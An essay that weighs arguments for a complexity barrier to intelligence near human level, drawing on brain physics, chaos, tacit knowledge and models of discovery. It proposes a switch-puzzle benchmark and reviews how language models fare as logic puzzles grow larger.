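The physics of the brain provides a better argument that the mind is near an optimum. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* describes how energy, noise and distance restrict what evolution can do with neurons.

The human brain is 2 percent of the body's weight but uses 20 percent of the calories the body burns at rest. Other great apes have brains of 20 to 40 billion neurons and must spend up to eight hours a day finding food. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel believes that humans can get enough energy for 86 billion neurons only because their ancestors learned to cook, which makes more of the energy in food available.

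Noise limits how small the parts of the brain can be. A neuron produces a signal by opening ion channels, which are protein valves in its membrane, and ordinary heat can flip a valve open or shut at random. A large cell has enough channels for these errors to average out. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and his collaborators calculated that a nerve fibre becomes impossibly noisy at about 150 to 200 nanometres wide. The thinnest fibres in the brain probably already send about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would send more than a hundred. Laughlin concludes that the fibres in the brain's grey matter are "pretty close to the physical limit".

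Making the brain bigger instead slows communication, because signals have further to travel. Thicker fibres carry signals faster, but doubling a fibre's width doubles its energy use and speeds up the signal by only about 40 percent. Wiring also takes up a larger share of bigger brains. Large mammals limit the wiring they need by grouping neurons into modules with few long-distance links between them.

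If these calculations are right, evolution may not be able to make a much better brain out of neurons. Very little of this applies to computers. An animal has to find food to power its brain, while a data centre's owner can buy more electricity. Transistors do suffer from noise, and according to the article, a single stray atom could disturb one smaller than 10 nanometres. But the newest chips when it appeared had features 14 nanometres across, which is already less than a tenth of the width at which a nerve fibre fails. Engineers can also start again with a new design, while evolution has to build on what already exists. Distance matters less too, because light travels a kilometre of optical fibre in about five microseconds, while even the fastest nerve signals, at around 100 metres a second, need more than a millisecond to cross a human head.

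Wiring is the limit most likely to matter for machines too, because it doesn't depend on the material. If every part of a system has to exchange information with every other part, the number of links grows roughly with the square of the number of parts, whether those parts are neurons or chips. But computers can grow much larger than a skull allows before they run into this problem.

The role of cooking also casts doubt on the idea that human level marks a general limit on minds. On Herculano-Houzel's account, brains grew from perhaps 40 billion neurons to 60 billion and then 86 billion after people began to use fire. If so, human level partly reflects how many neurons our ancestors could feed by foraging and cooking. It would be a strange coincidence if that were also the level at which problems become too interconnected for any mind to make much progress.

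### What other animals suggest

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern compares species to argue that diminishing returns don't imply a nearby limit. A house mouse has about 71 million neurons, 284 times as many as a fly's 250,000, but few people would call it 284 times as clever. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse and doesn't seem 11 times as good at catching mice. Humans have 113 times as many neurons as cats.

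Gwern infers that, at every brain size, each additional neuron has brought less than the one before. Humans nevertheless drove other species extinct, remade much of the planet and went to the Moon. Someone who had noticed these diminishing returns in mice and predicted that larger brains would achieve little more would have been badly wrong. Gwern makes the same point with a parable about two worms, which have 302 neurons each. One argues that an animal with a thousand neurons could be only slightly better at being a worm.

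However, counting neurons is a crude way to compare minds. Elephants have about 267 billion, three times as many as humans, but Scientific American reports that 97 percent of an elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, where they coordinate its steps. A cow's brain is more than a hundred times the size of a mouse's, but the cow is no smarter. The neuroscientist Gerhard Roth says that intelligence across species correlates closely only with the number of neurons in the cortex and how fast they work. The returns might look quite different if plotted against those two measures. There is also no agreed scale of animal intelligence, so the claim that returns diminish rests on an impression of how intelligent animals such as cats are.

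The Moon landing is also weak evidence about neurons. For most of human history, people lived as foragers with brains about the same size as today's, and they reached the Moon only after thousands of years of accumulating and writing down knowledge. Some of what Gwern credits to a larger brain is therefore due to culture. The comparison shows that evolution hit no barrier between flies and people, which weakens any argument that infers a limit directly from diminishing returns. But it stops at humans, so it provides no evidence about whether there is a barrier above human level.

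### Chaos and the limits of prediction

Even if a mind much better than a human's is possible, it might not be able to do much more than a human can if the world is too unpredictable. Weather, for example, is chaotic, so small measurement errors grow exponentially.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that errors in a temperature forecast double every two days, and that the forecast is useless once it is wrong by 3.2 degrees. If the first measurement is wrong by 0.1 degrees, the error grows to 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.6 and then 3.2 degrees. That is five doublings, so the forecast is useful for ten days. In general, the useful time is

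*T* = *d* × log₂(*E*/*e*),

where *d* is the doubling time, *E* is the largest tolerable error and *e* is the error in the first measurement. More precise instruments extend the forecast as follows:

| Error in first measurement | Useful forecast |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 degrees | 10 days |
| 0.01 degrees | about 17 days |
| 0.001 degrees | about 23 days |
| 0.0001 degrees | about 30 days |

Each tenfold gain in precision extends the forecast by 6.6 days. To forecast 100 days ahead instead of ten, the forecaster would need measurements about 35 trillion times as precise. There is no strict limit on how far ahead one can forecast, but the required precision grows so fast that the effect is nearly the same as a strict limit.

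Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, attributes to Anderson (2010) and Lawrence (2016) the argument that the complexity of the environment limits how predictable it is, and therefore how useful intelligence can be. In his summary, a more intelligent agent would, past a certain point, need exponentially more resources to evaluate a vastly growing number of possibilities. The limit on prediction would apply to human societies as well as to weather.

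Sotala accepts that these limits are real, but he replies that a limit on prediction "does not imply that humans would be particularly close to" it, and that AI might still pass quickly from below human level to above it. He concludes that AI could improve substantially on human intelligence.

Whether people are close to the limit varies by field. Sotala names three things that restrict a long-range forecast: errors in the data, errors in the model and the time available for computing. A more intelligent forecaster can build a better model and make better use of the data. Where the model is already good, as it may be for tomorrow's weather, most of the remaining error comes from the instruments, and more intelligence adds little. Human level is very high in that case because human forecasters have satellites and a supercomputer.

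In other fields, people may be doing badly for reasons that a machine could overcome. Sotala reproduces a 1992 comparison of professions by Shanteau. It lists weather forecasters among the professions with good performance, along with chess masters and accountants, even though weather is chaotic. Forecasters face the same task every day and soon find out whether they were right. Stockbrokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists are listed among those with poor performance. Shanteau gives poor feedback as one reason, and a machine that could learn from the outcomes of millions of cases might do better. But if the outcomes are also close to random, the machine would have little to learn from them. Poor human performance alone doesn't show whether the problem is poor feedback or randomness.

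### Knowledge that reasoning can't supply

In their 2023 Gradient essay *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, which Newman's footnote quotes, Ramani and Wang give another reason to doubt that more intelligence would help much. They argue that a large share of human knowledge is tacit: people can use it but have never written it down and may be unable to. For example, a beginner with a detailed recipe and an excellent kitchen still won't cook a great meal. Ramani and Wang say that in their own work, as a journalist and an AI researcher, they constantly run into questions that some expert can answer but that have no good answer online or in books. They think this supports the idea that "pure, centralized, cerebral intelligence" has diminishing returns.

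This is a serious problem for a machine that only reads, but less so for one that can ask the expert, watch the cook or practise. Ramani and Wang themselves suggest that AI may have to learn by doing, though they find it hard to imagine this in high-stakes work such as running a multinational firm or teaching a child to swim. Those are reasonable examples, but people learn such jobs from a few years of experience, and what one copy of an AI system learned could be passed to all the others. Each person also has only a tiny part of humanity's tacit knowledge. The argument is therefore a reason to doubt that one system could replace a whole economy, but it has little bearing on whether a system could surpass any one person.

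The essay also argues that the hardest step holds back everything else. If an economy is half writing and half construction, and AI makes only the writing a hundred times faster, the economy may no more than double in size, because the construction takes as long as before. Making the AI writer more intelligent would not raise that limit.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, listed such limits in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. They include the speed of the outside world (cells and animals grow at their own pace), missing data, the inherent complexity of some systems, constraints that come from people, and the laws of physics. Only inherent complexity resembles Newman's conjecture. Amodei's example is a chaotic system, which even a very powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead than people with computers do today. He didn't expect these limits to hold progress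 near the human pace, and he guessed that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years.

### A model of how intelligence speeds discovery

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, turns the idea of a limited return to intelligence into a mathematical model. An agent faces a pool of hypotheses, some productive and some not, and tests them one at a time. Its intelligence is a number *β* between 0 and 1. With probability *β* the agent picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks one at random. If a share *r* of the pool is productive, the chance that its next test succeeds is

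*β* + (1 − *β*)*r*.

Luuk gives a "regular" agent a *β* of 0.1 and a superintelligent one a *β* of 0.9. When 5 percent of the hypotheses are productive, the regular agent succeeds in 14.5 percent of its tests and the superintelligent agent in 90.5 percent, so it makes discoveries about six times as fast. As productive hypotheses become rarer, the ratio rises towards nine (0.9/0.1) but never exceeds it. When half of them are productive, the ratio is only about 1.7, because even random guesses often succeed.

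He then ran simulations with 100 real hypotheses, and in most scenarios he added up to nine useless ones for every real one. The value of each real hypothesis depended on two to six others, and the agent could test some of them only after confirming earlier ones. The superintelligent agent finished 1.8 to 8.9 times as fast as the regular one. In the scenario that represented physical research, where each test took 100 units of time, the regular agent needed 8,753 units on average and the superintelligent one 979. An agent that always chose perfectly needed 902. Luuk concludes that extra intelligence saves only the time spent on useless tests, and that nobody can avoid the necessary ones.

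The ceiling of nine follows from the two values of *β*, which are assumptions. If the weaker agent has a *β* of 0.009, the ceiling is 100, and in the physical scenario the simulated advantage was about 55. The model includes no measurement of where human researchers lie on this scale. If the regular agent does stand for a human, people aren't close to the limit, because a perfect chooser is nearly ten times as fast. Amodei happened to guess about the same speed-up for biology.

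For a complexity barrier, the way the agents search matters more. They change one thing at a time and keep the change only if it helps immediately. Suppose two changes each do harm alone but work very well together. An agent in this model will normally reject both and never try the pair, however intelligent it is. All the agents therefore end up with about the same result, and intelligence affects only how soon they get there. Luuk argues that better planning could change the order of the discoveries but couldn't reduce the number of confirmations needed. That may be true if every agent is going to reach the same solution, but an agent that could see how facts combine might find a better one that the others would never reach. Problems with many interacting facts require this ability.

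The model also assumes that each test takes a fixed amount of time. Luuk calls this its strongest assumption and says that better instruments could make later tests much faster. The agents in his simulations typically confirmed between nine and twelve hypotheses. A researcher who designed one experiment to settle three of them at once could finish sooner than the model's perfect agent, although developing and checking the new method would also take time.

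His point about necessary tests holds for much of science. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it only in 2012, and a clinical trial takes years no matter how clever the drug's inventor is. But the need for tests limits how fast a system can learn about the physical world, not how intelligent it can be, and it matters less for work that is mostly running software. In the digital scenario, the superintelligent agent needed 10.5 units of time instead of 979, and Luuk treats purely digital work as the main exception to his argument.

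### Small advantages, and control without prediction

Even if the best possible minds would be only slightly better than people, Gwern's point that small advantages can bring large rewards still applies. Besides chess, *Complexity no Bar to AI* uses differences among humans as an example. Most people can repeat between three and seven digits backwards, a narrow range, yet modest differences in ability help determine who does cutting-edge research. One explanation is that success often requires several things at once, such as motivation, intelligence and creativity, and their effects multiply. A person who is 10 percent better than a rival at each of ten such things is about 2.6 times as good overall.

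Advantages add up only if they are real and keep recurring. A person who buys one lottery ticket has no edge to accumulate, and a better mind would have almost none in fields where outcomes are nearly random.

Another reply is that people don't always need to predict what they can control. Gwern quotes a line that Freeman Dyson attributed to John von Neumann, from a lecture on weather around 1950: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." Gwern doubts that von Neumann used those exact words. The reasoning is that an unstable system magnifies small pushes as well as small errors. If errors double every two days, the effect of a small push also doubles, growing 32-fold in ten days.

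Balancing a broom upright on one hand shows how this can work. Nobody can predict a minute ahead which way an untouched broom will fall, because that depends on tiny movements at the start. But a person can keep it upright for a minute by repeatedly looking, forecasting a moment ahead and making a small correction, without the one-minute prediction that chaos makes so hard to compute.

Weather is much harder to control than a broom. The controller would have to know the state of the atmosphere well enough to choose the right push, and would need machinery that could deliver it in time. In a market or a war, other people are pushing too. Access to the system and the power to act on it matter most in these cases, and Luuk separates both from intelligence. A machine that forecasts no better than people could still achieve far more than they do if it could observe and correct a system faster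 and someone had connected it to the controls.

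## How could a complexity barrier be detected?

Researchers would have to measure where people or machines reach their limits, because they can't work it out from the mathematics of interacting facts. Ordinary benchmarks are not much help, because their harder questions are often longer, call for more specialised knowledge and need longer answers, and any of these could lower an AI system's score. A test for a complexity barrier has to vary the interactions between facts and keep everything else the same.

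### Designing the test

Imagine a machine with 200 switches. Each problem comes with a manual, and the solver has to set every switch so that the machine runs. For some switches, the manual gives the setting. The others are subject to overlapping rules, like the conditions in 3-SAT. Each rule forbids one combination, such as "switch 12 on, switch 40 off and switch 97 on".

The number of interacting facts is the number of switches that appear in these rules, and the interaction order is the number of switches in each rule. A researcher can change the two independently. Irrelevant text about the machine's history keeps every manual the same length, and the answer always consists of 200 settings. The task requires no outside knowledge because the machine is imaginary. A short program can check any answer against the rules.

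The number of rules also affects how hard a puzzle is. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses logic puzzles of this kind, sets the number of variables and the number of rules separately. It notes that random puzzles with three variables per rule are hardest at about 4.26 rules per variable. Such a puzzle with 40 variables would therefore be hardest with about 170 rules.

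The closest existing test is probably *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026). It varies "relational complexity", the smallest number of independent things a solver must consider together to take one step. The idea comes from Halford's research on people. In one chemistry task, a model has to say whether a set of molecules all share the same formula. The relational complexity stays at two whether there are five molecules or 50, because the model can compare each one with a single formula in turn. Other tasks raise the relational complexity directly.

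The order of a problem is hard to count, though, because it can depend on whether the solver already knows the rule. In one of REL's number puzzles, each entry is the remainder when the sum of its six neighbours is divided by seven, and the order counts as six. Discovering that rule may well require looking at all six neighbours at once, but a solver that knows it can add the numbers two at a time. A good test would report the order that remains when the solver uses the best known shortcut.

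The researcher then gives a model perhaps 100 new problems at each size and plots the share it solves. The threshold is the size at which this share falls to half. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) uses almost the same measure, the smallest number of simultaneous writing instructions at which a model follows all of them less than half the time. The measure doesn't work for yes-or-no questions, because guessing gets half of them right. The 200 switches avoid this problem because a random setting would almost never work.

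One curve provides little evidence, so the researcher would repeat the test with several generations of models and with different amounts of computation, both in training and in answering. More computation in training can partly replace computation in answering, and vice versa. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) found that in the board game Hex, ten times as much computation in training could replace about 15 times as much during play.

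Using more computation to answer a question doesn't always improve accuracy. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that some models became less accurate on logic-grid puzzles when they reasoned for longer, so the researcher should record each model's best result across several computation budgets. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model's accuracy levels off as it uses more computation to answer. This shows the limit of that model, and a larger or newer one may be more accurate.

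Skilled people should do the same problems without help, with pen and paper, and with a computer. Their results are needed to tell whether a model's limit is near human level. Tests of people, like tests of models, should separate the effects of length and complexity. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026), participants kept track of objects in stories, and the more complex stories were also longer. The researchers therefore varied where in the story the relevant object appeared. Its position made no significant difference, but in one version of the task, accuracy fell from 87 percent on the simplest stories to 65 percent on the most complex.

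### What each hypothesis predicts

Suppose a model has a threshold size of 40 facts, and the researcher increases its computation tenfold three times. The table shows how the threshold might change. The figures for a ceiling are invented. The figures for rising computational requirements are for a solver that must check every group of facts (steep) or only every pair (gentle).

| Hypothesis | Prediction | Start | ×10 | ×100 | ×1,000 |
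| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ceiling | Gains shrink towards zero | 40 | 55 | 59 | 60 |
| Steeply rising cost | Each tenfold increase adds the same few facts | 40 | 43 | 47 | 50 |
| Gently rising cost | Threshold grows, but more slowly than computation | 40 | 125 | 395 | 1,250 |
| No barrier | Threshold grows at least as fast as computation | 40 | 400 | 4,000 | 40,000 |

The sign of a ceiling is that gains shrink as the budget grows, here from 15 facts to four and then to one. A low threshold doesn't identify a ceiling, because at every budget after the first, the model with a ceiling handles more facts than the one with steeply rising resource requirements.

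Even that would not prove that the next gain will be zero. The philosopher Toby Ord, writing for Forethought, similarly argues that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out explosive growth unless one assumes a particular form of curve. He also lists several kinds of ceiling, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and available training data. If one family of models levels off, any of these could be the cause. A complexity barrier, however, should stop systems with very different designs at about the same level.

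Newman's conjecture could mean that AI ability has a ceiling or that further gains require steeply more resources. A gentle rise in the resources required would hardly count as a barrier. The conjecture is easier to test because it places the barrier near human level. If skilled people have a threshold of 45 and the curves for many kinds of model flatten soon after 45, the conjecture gains support. If the curves go well past 45 without bending, there is no barrier near human level for this kind of problem.

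Jones's study is a good example of this experiment. In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens and try to connect opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and found that the computation needed for perfect play rose about sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and column. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in computation adds only three to four rows and columns to the largest board a network can play perfectly.

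Jones also found that results on small boards accurately predicted results on larger ones. A researcher could look for a barrier in the same way, by fitting a curve to small problems, using it to predict how much computation larger ones need, and checking whether the actual amount suddenly rises above the prediction. Jones saw no such jump, though he noted that this might be peculiar to a game with such simple rules.

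### Small errors that add up

A system can be very good at handling each interaction and still fail at most large problems. Suppose it has to consider every pair of facts, has an independent 0.1 percent chance of getting each pair wrong, and fails if it makes a single mistake. With *n* facts, its chance of success is

0.999^(*n*(*n* − 1)/2).

It solves 83 percent of problems with 20 facts, 17 percent of those with 60, and fewer than 1 percent of those with 100. It fails on half the problems with about 38 facts. On a graph, this looks very much like a system reaching its limit at around 40 facts.

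But if the chance of error falls to 0.01 percent per pair, the threshold rises to about 118 facts. Cutting the error rate tenfold multiplies the threshold by about 3.2 (the square root of ten), and another tenfold cut would raise it to about 373. A falling curve alone therefore doesn't show a ceiling. A second check that caught nine out of ten mistakes would raise the threshold from 38 to 118, though each pair would have to be examined twice.

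The gain from greater reliability also depends on how many facts it takes to produce an error. If errors come from single facts instead of pairs, the same improvement raises the threshold from about 690 to 6,900. If they come from triples, the threshold rises only from about 17 to 36.

A researcher can check whether small errors explain a failure by plotting the success rate that those errors alone would produce. *Casper* (2026) does this in a test where a program adds up handwritten digits. Next to the results, it plots 0.995^*n*, the success rate of a system that reads each of *n* digits with 99.5 percent accuracy and makes no other mistakes. That rate is about 28 percent for 256 digits. Small errors are enough to explain results on this curve, but results well below it would suggest that something else gets harder as problems grow.

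Real errors may not be independent. In *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025), Zhang, Sun and colleagues proposed that an ideal reasoning model's accuracy should fall exponentially with the number of steps. A model that gets one question right 80 percent of the time and an unrelated one 70 percent of the time should then answer both correctly in 56 percent of attempts. The models they tested often departed widely from this rule. So the researcher should measure error rates at several problem sizes and not assume that the rate on small problems will hold for large ones.

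### Other misleading failures

A cap on a model's output can look like a limit on its intelligence. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and most tests cap the number. If a model needs 20 tokens to consider each pair of facts, a cap of 16,384 tokens leaves room for about 819 pairs, which is every pair among roughly 40 facts. The model would fail with more facts than that, however capable it was. Verma (2026) reports a real case in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*. On one family of logic formulas, every counted attempt by a reasoning model hit a 16,384-token cap, although these were the easiest of the unsolvable formulas for a conventional solving program.

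The limit on output length doesn't explain every failure. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found that several models wrote less once puzzles passed a certain complexity, although they were well below their limits. By recording the length of every answer, a researcher can tell whether a model reached its limit or stopped well short of it.

As a generator adds rules to a problem, the rules become more likely to contradict each other and leave the problem with no solution. Failing an impossible problem doesn't show a weakness in the solver. Vasileva had to reject about 32 percent of combinations of four writing instructions and about 98 percent of combinations of 12. The few large combinations that remained may have been unusual, so she also checked that their instructions were no harder individually. In the switch problem, the generator can guarantee a solution by choosing a setting first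 and then writing only rules that the setting satisfies.

A model may also have seen a puzzle or its solution during training. *BeyondBench* (2025) guards against this by generating new puzzles with randomly chosen names and conditions. Another check is to relabel a problem without changing its logic, as Verma did by renaming the variables and shuffling the conditions in a well-known type of formula. One model's accuracy fell from 100 percent to about 7 percent, which suggests that it had relied on how the problem looked. Another model scored close to zero on both versions, so relabelling could show little about what it relied on.

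A model that can write and run programs may solve the switch problem by calling existing software, in which case the threshold reflects the software as much as the model. But Newman's conjecture is about how capable AI can become, and an AI system will normally have a computer. It makes sense to run the test both with and without tools, comparing a model without tools to a person without them, and a model with a programming environment to a programmer with the same one.

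Problems are hardest to use as tests when nobody can check the answers. Jones stopped at 9×9 because that was the largest board on which his reference program could play perfectly. Matches between systems on bigger boards can still show which one is stronger, but not how far either is from perfect play. The switch problem doesn't have this drawback. Scientific research often has no answer to check against until someone has done the experiment, so this kind of test can't cover much of the work where a barrier would matter most.

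Finally, a task can itself limit how well any system can perform. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports that programs for the board games Connect Four and Pentago became steadily stronger as they used more computation, until they reached perfect play.

### The choice of scale

Progress can seem to speed up or slow down depending on how researchers measure it. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual measure of players' strength. But Elo is a logarithm of a more basic quantity that determines the odds of winning, so the same programs' odds of beating a player of fixed strength have improved exponentially.

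Suppose a program starts level with an opponent who never improves, and gains 100 Elo points a year. Every 400 points multiply its odds of winning by ten, so if draws don't count, its odds are 10 to 1 after four years, 100 to 1 after eight and 1,000 to 1 after 12. Its share of wins rises from 50 percent to 91, then 99, then 99.9. The same progress is steady when measured in Elo points, grows exponentially when measured in odds, and levels off as if it had reached a ceiling when measured in share of wins.

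The same thing happens with the system that makes small errors on pairs of facts:

| Chance of error per pair | Success with 100 facts | Threshold size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 38 |
| 0.01% | 61% | 118 |
| 0.001% | 95% | 373 |
| 0.0001% | 99.5% | 1,178 |

The first and last improvements both made the system ten times as reliable, but judged by success rate, the first looks like a breakthrough and the last looks almost worthless. This is a good reason to report the threshold size instead of a score on problems of one size. But each improvement multiplies the threshold by about 3.2 if size is measured in facts and by ten if it is measured in pairs, so whether returns are diminishing still depends on the measure.

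According to Forethought, some conclusions don't depend on this choice of scale. If a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm. A true ceiling in playing strength would therefore show up in both Elo points and odds. The share of wins can't exceed 100 percent whether or not playing strength has a ceiling. So a claim that capability has stopped rising on an open-ended scale is much stronger than a claim that it is rising more slowly.

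### Newman's four indicators

*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* suggests watching four things for signs of runaway self-improvement: progress compared with research inputs, the level of work AI does, dependence on human-made data, and the cost of running AI systems. Newman didn't offer these as tests of his complexity conjecture, and some could distinguish a complexity barrier from a shortage of chips or data much better than others.

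Newman would look first at how fast capabilities improve compared with spending on research and development. In *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, he argues that progress that depends on exponentially growing budgets is evidence against a runaway process, because budgets must eventually level off. Computation is a better measure than total spending for detecting a barrier, because when chips are scarce, a laboratory might spend twice as much and get hardly any more computation. If a system improves whenever it gets more chips, a chip shortage was holding it back. If it doesn't improve, it may have met a barrier, but the cause may also be a lack of good training data or of new ideas from its designers.

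Newman expected self-improvement to have little effect until AI no longer needed human-made data, so a plateau before then could reflect a shortage of data rather than a complexity barrier. A system that learns by playing against itself, or from problems whose answers a program can check, isn't limited to what people have written. If it stalled despite having plenty of chips, a shortage of human data couldn't be the reason. Ord notes that much recent progress has come from training on tasks with checkable answers, and that performance may level off where answers can't be checked. A plateau would be much better evidence of a barrier if it also appeared on checkable problems and set in as more facts interacted, since a plateau only in fields without such checks would suggest poor feedback.

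The level of work that AI does is less useful for detecting a complexity barrier. Newman wanted to see whether AI would move from routine coding to improving training algorithms or designing new kinds of network, which he considered necessary but not sufficient for a runaway process. An AI system might fail at such work because too many facts interact, or because few researchers have written down how they do it. If AI did the work well but progress didn't speed up, the cause might be a lack of chips for testing its ideas.

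Newman was interested in running costs because self-improvement works best if AI is much cheaper than human researchers. Costs in dollars depend on the price of chips, so a rise could come from a chip shortage rather than a complexity barrier. The amount of computation per solved problem is more informative, because a shortage doesn't change how much computation a problem needs. If that amount rose steeply with every added fact, even with the best available methods, it would be direct evidence that the computation needed grows with complexity. An average over everything AI does would not show this, since it could rise because people are giving AI longer tasks.

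Tracking computation and human-made data together could therefore rule out a shortage of either, but not a shortage of good ideas. The switch problem could help distinguish a shortage of ideas from a complexity barrier. If researchers are running out of ideas, new models should improve slowly on problems with few interacting facts as well as on those with many, except where there is little room left to improve. If there is a complexity barrier, models should keep improving on the problems with few interacting facts but remain unable to solve those with many.

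## What happens to AI systems when interacting facts are added?

AI systems usually do worse as puzzles get bigger and their rules overlap more. People do too, so the decline alone isn't evidence of a barrier. Whether it suggests one depends on how sudden it is, whether interactions between facts cause it, and whether newer models can solve harder puzzles than older ones.

### Nine puzzles at rising levels of difficulty

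*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* describes tests of six models on nine kinds of puzzle. Some require the solver to satisfy many overlapping rules at once, such as Sudoku, SAT (the family of logic problems that includes 3-SAT) and graph colouring, where linked points in a network must have different colours. Others require a long series of moves. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

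The researchers set five or six levels of difficulty for each puzzle. The models had to write out their answers without running code. A program checked each attempt and recorded a pass, a failure or a "collapse", which meant the model gave no complete, readable answer.

Average success rates were high at level 1 and fell most steeply between levels 3 and 4, but the puzzles differed widely:

| Puzzle | How far the models got |
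| --- | --- |
| SAT | Most failed from level 3, but GPT-5 Pro passed every level up to 6 |
| Tower of Hanoi | All but Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 collapsed at level 4 |
| Water Jug | All passed level 3, only Gemini 3 Pro passed level 4, and none passed level 5 |
| Rubik's Cube | All passed level 3, and only DeepSeek V3.2 passed level 6 |
| Sudoku | Only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 passed level 1, and none passed a higher level |

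The researchers conclude that models tend to fail earlier when many constraints interact, as in Sudoku, SAT and graph colouring. A complexity barrier would have this effect, but the results only weakly support the researchers' conclusion. Graph colouring was among the puzzles with moderate to high average scores. GPT-5 Pro solved SAT at every level, yet no model solved level 5 of Water Jug, a puzzle with two jugs and six possible actions. The researchers set the levels separately for each puzzle, so level 4 of one may be much harder than level 4 of another.

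The Sudoku scores are surprisingly low, and four of the six models failed even the easiest level. The models had to return the finished grid as a string of 81 digits, and any answer in the wrong format failed automatically. Some of these failures may therefore be mistakes in writing out the string.

It is also hard to tell how sudden the declines were. The results give a single outcome for each model at each level of each puzzle. If each outcome comes from one attempt, a model whose true success rate falls from 90 percent to 60 and then 30 over three levels would most likely pass the first two and fail the third, which would look like a sudden collapse. The researchers define the point of collapse as the level where success falls fastest, but even a gradual decline usually has such a level.

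### A board puzzle with a gradual decline

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PRIME*, found a much gentler decline on the N-Queens puzzle, in which *N* chess queens must be placed on an *N*×*N* board so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. All but one of the queens were already in place, and the model had to name the column for the last one. They tested seven open models with 8 billion to 120 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), using written instructions alone. With detailed instructions, the models' average accuracy fell from 97.7 percent on 4×4 boards to 79.4 percent on 12×12 boards.

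Xu and colleagues suggest that such a gradual decline reflects genuine reasoning about constraints, but their version of the puzzle requires hardly any. No two queens share a column, so the last queen must go in the only empty column. On a 12×12 board, the model only has to find which number from 1 to 12 is missing from a list of 11. The diagonals make the full puzzle difficult, but the solver can ignore them here. A larger board therefore makes the list longer without adding interactions that the solver has to work out.

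The wording of the instructions made a bigger difference than the size of the board. With a short request to place the final queen, the models averaged 37.4 percent. A detailed version listed the rules, told the models to check each possible column against every queen, and included worked examples. It raised the average to 90.0 percent but took 1.56 times as long. The smallest model improved from 24.3 to 83.8 percent. Testing with only the short request would have badly underestimated what these models could do. The worked examples used 4×4 and 5×5 boards, though, so they may have helped most on the smallest boards.

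### Why some curves fall faster than others

As puzzles get bigger, the number of steps needed to solve them can grow at very different rates. The Tower of Hanoi takes 2^*n* − 1 moves with *n* disks, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution. If a model makes each move correctly 99.9 percent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will solve about 77 percent of puzzles with eight disks, 36 percent with ten and 2 percent with 12. This drop looks like a collapse, even though the model is equally reliable on each move.

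In Checker Jumping, the solver swaps two rows of *n* counters by sliding and jumping them, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. This grows much more slowly than the Tower of Hanoi. Following a chain of *n* instructions takes only *n* steps. The table shows the largest size at which a model would still succeed at least half the time:

| Task | 99.9% accuracy per step | 99.99% accuracy per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
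| Chain of instructions | 692 instructions | 6,931 instructions |
| Checker Jumping | 25 counters a side | 82 counters a side |
| Tower of Hanoi | 9 disks | 12 disks |

Sinha and colleagues argued in 2025 that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete. But a gain that lets a model complete a chain of steps ten times as long lets it solve a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with only three more disks.

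Steep declines in AI performance on the Tower of Hanoi are poor evidence for a complexity barrier. The puzzle takes many moves, but a simple repeating rule gives every one, and a program of a few lines can solve it. Boolean satisfiability (SAT) is a better test because its constraints share variables.

If accumulated mistakes are the main problem, checking the work along the way should help. Xu and colleagues built a system in which one AI agent takes a step, another checks it, and a third decides whether to go back. Average accuracy on 86 tasks rose from 26.8 percent to 93.8 percent, and accuracy on long division rose from 16 to 94 percent. Repeated checking contributed most, but extra training and making several attempts at each task also helped.

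Xu and colleagues also cite an earlier system, MAKER, which divided a task among many small agents and reliably completed a million steps, about as many as the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks needs. So a model that goes wrong after a few hundred steps on its own can be part of a system that completes many more, if the task divides into small steps and something can check them.

### Does accuracy fall exponentially?

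Zhang and colleagues proposed a law that accuracy falls exponentially with the number of steps, and tested it on ten models with 1.5 billion to 80 billion parameters. They wrote 40 questions about mathematics, science, language and code, and made 30 versions of each. Version 1 applied an operation once, version 2 applied it twice, and so on. The models answered each version eight times.

Accuracy fell as the number of steps increased, with a rank correlation between −0.87 and −0.98. A correlation of −1 would mean that accuracy fell with every added step. But a rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores, so accuracies of 90, 80 and 70 percent give the same correlation of −1 as accuracies of 90, 89 and 2 percent. The correlation therefore doesn't show whether accuracy fell exponentially, linearly or suddenly.

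Zhang and colleagues ran a more demanding test. They joined 250 pairs of unrelated mathematics questions and checked whether each model's accuracy on a pair equalled the product of its accuracies on the two questions alone. They compared logarithms, which should add up if the accuracies multiply. The typical error was between 0.7 and 2.4 times the size of the predicted value, so the rule failed badly. Some of this error may be noise, because eight attempts at a question can measure accuracy only in steps of 12.5 percentage points.

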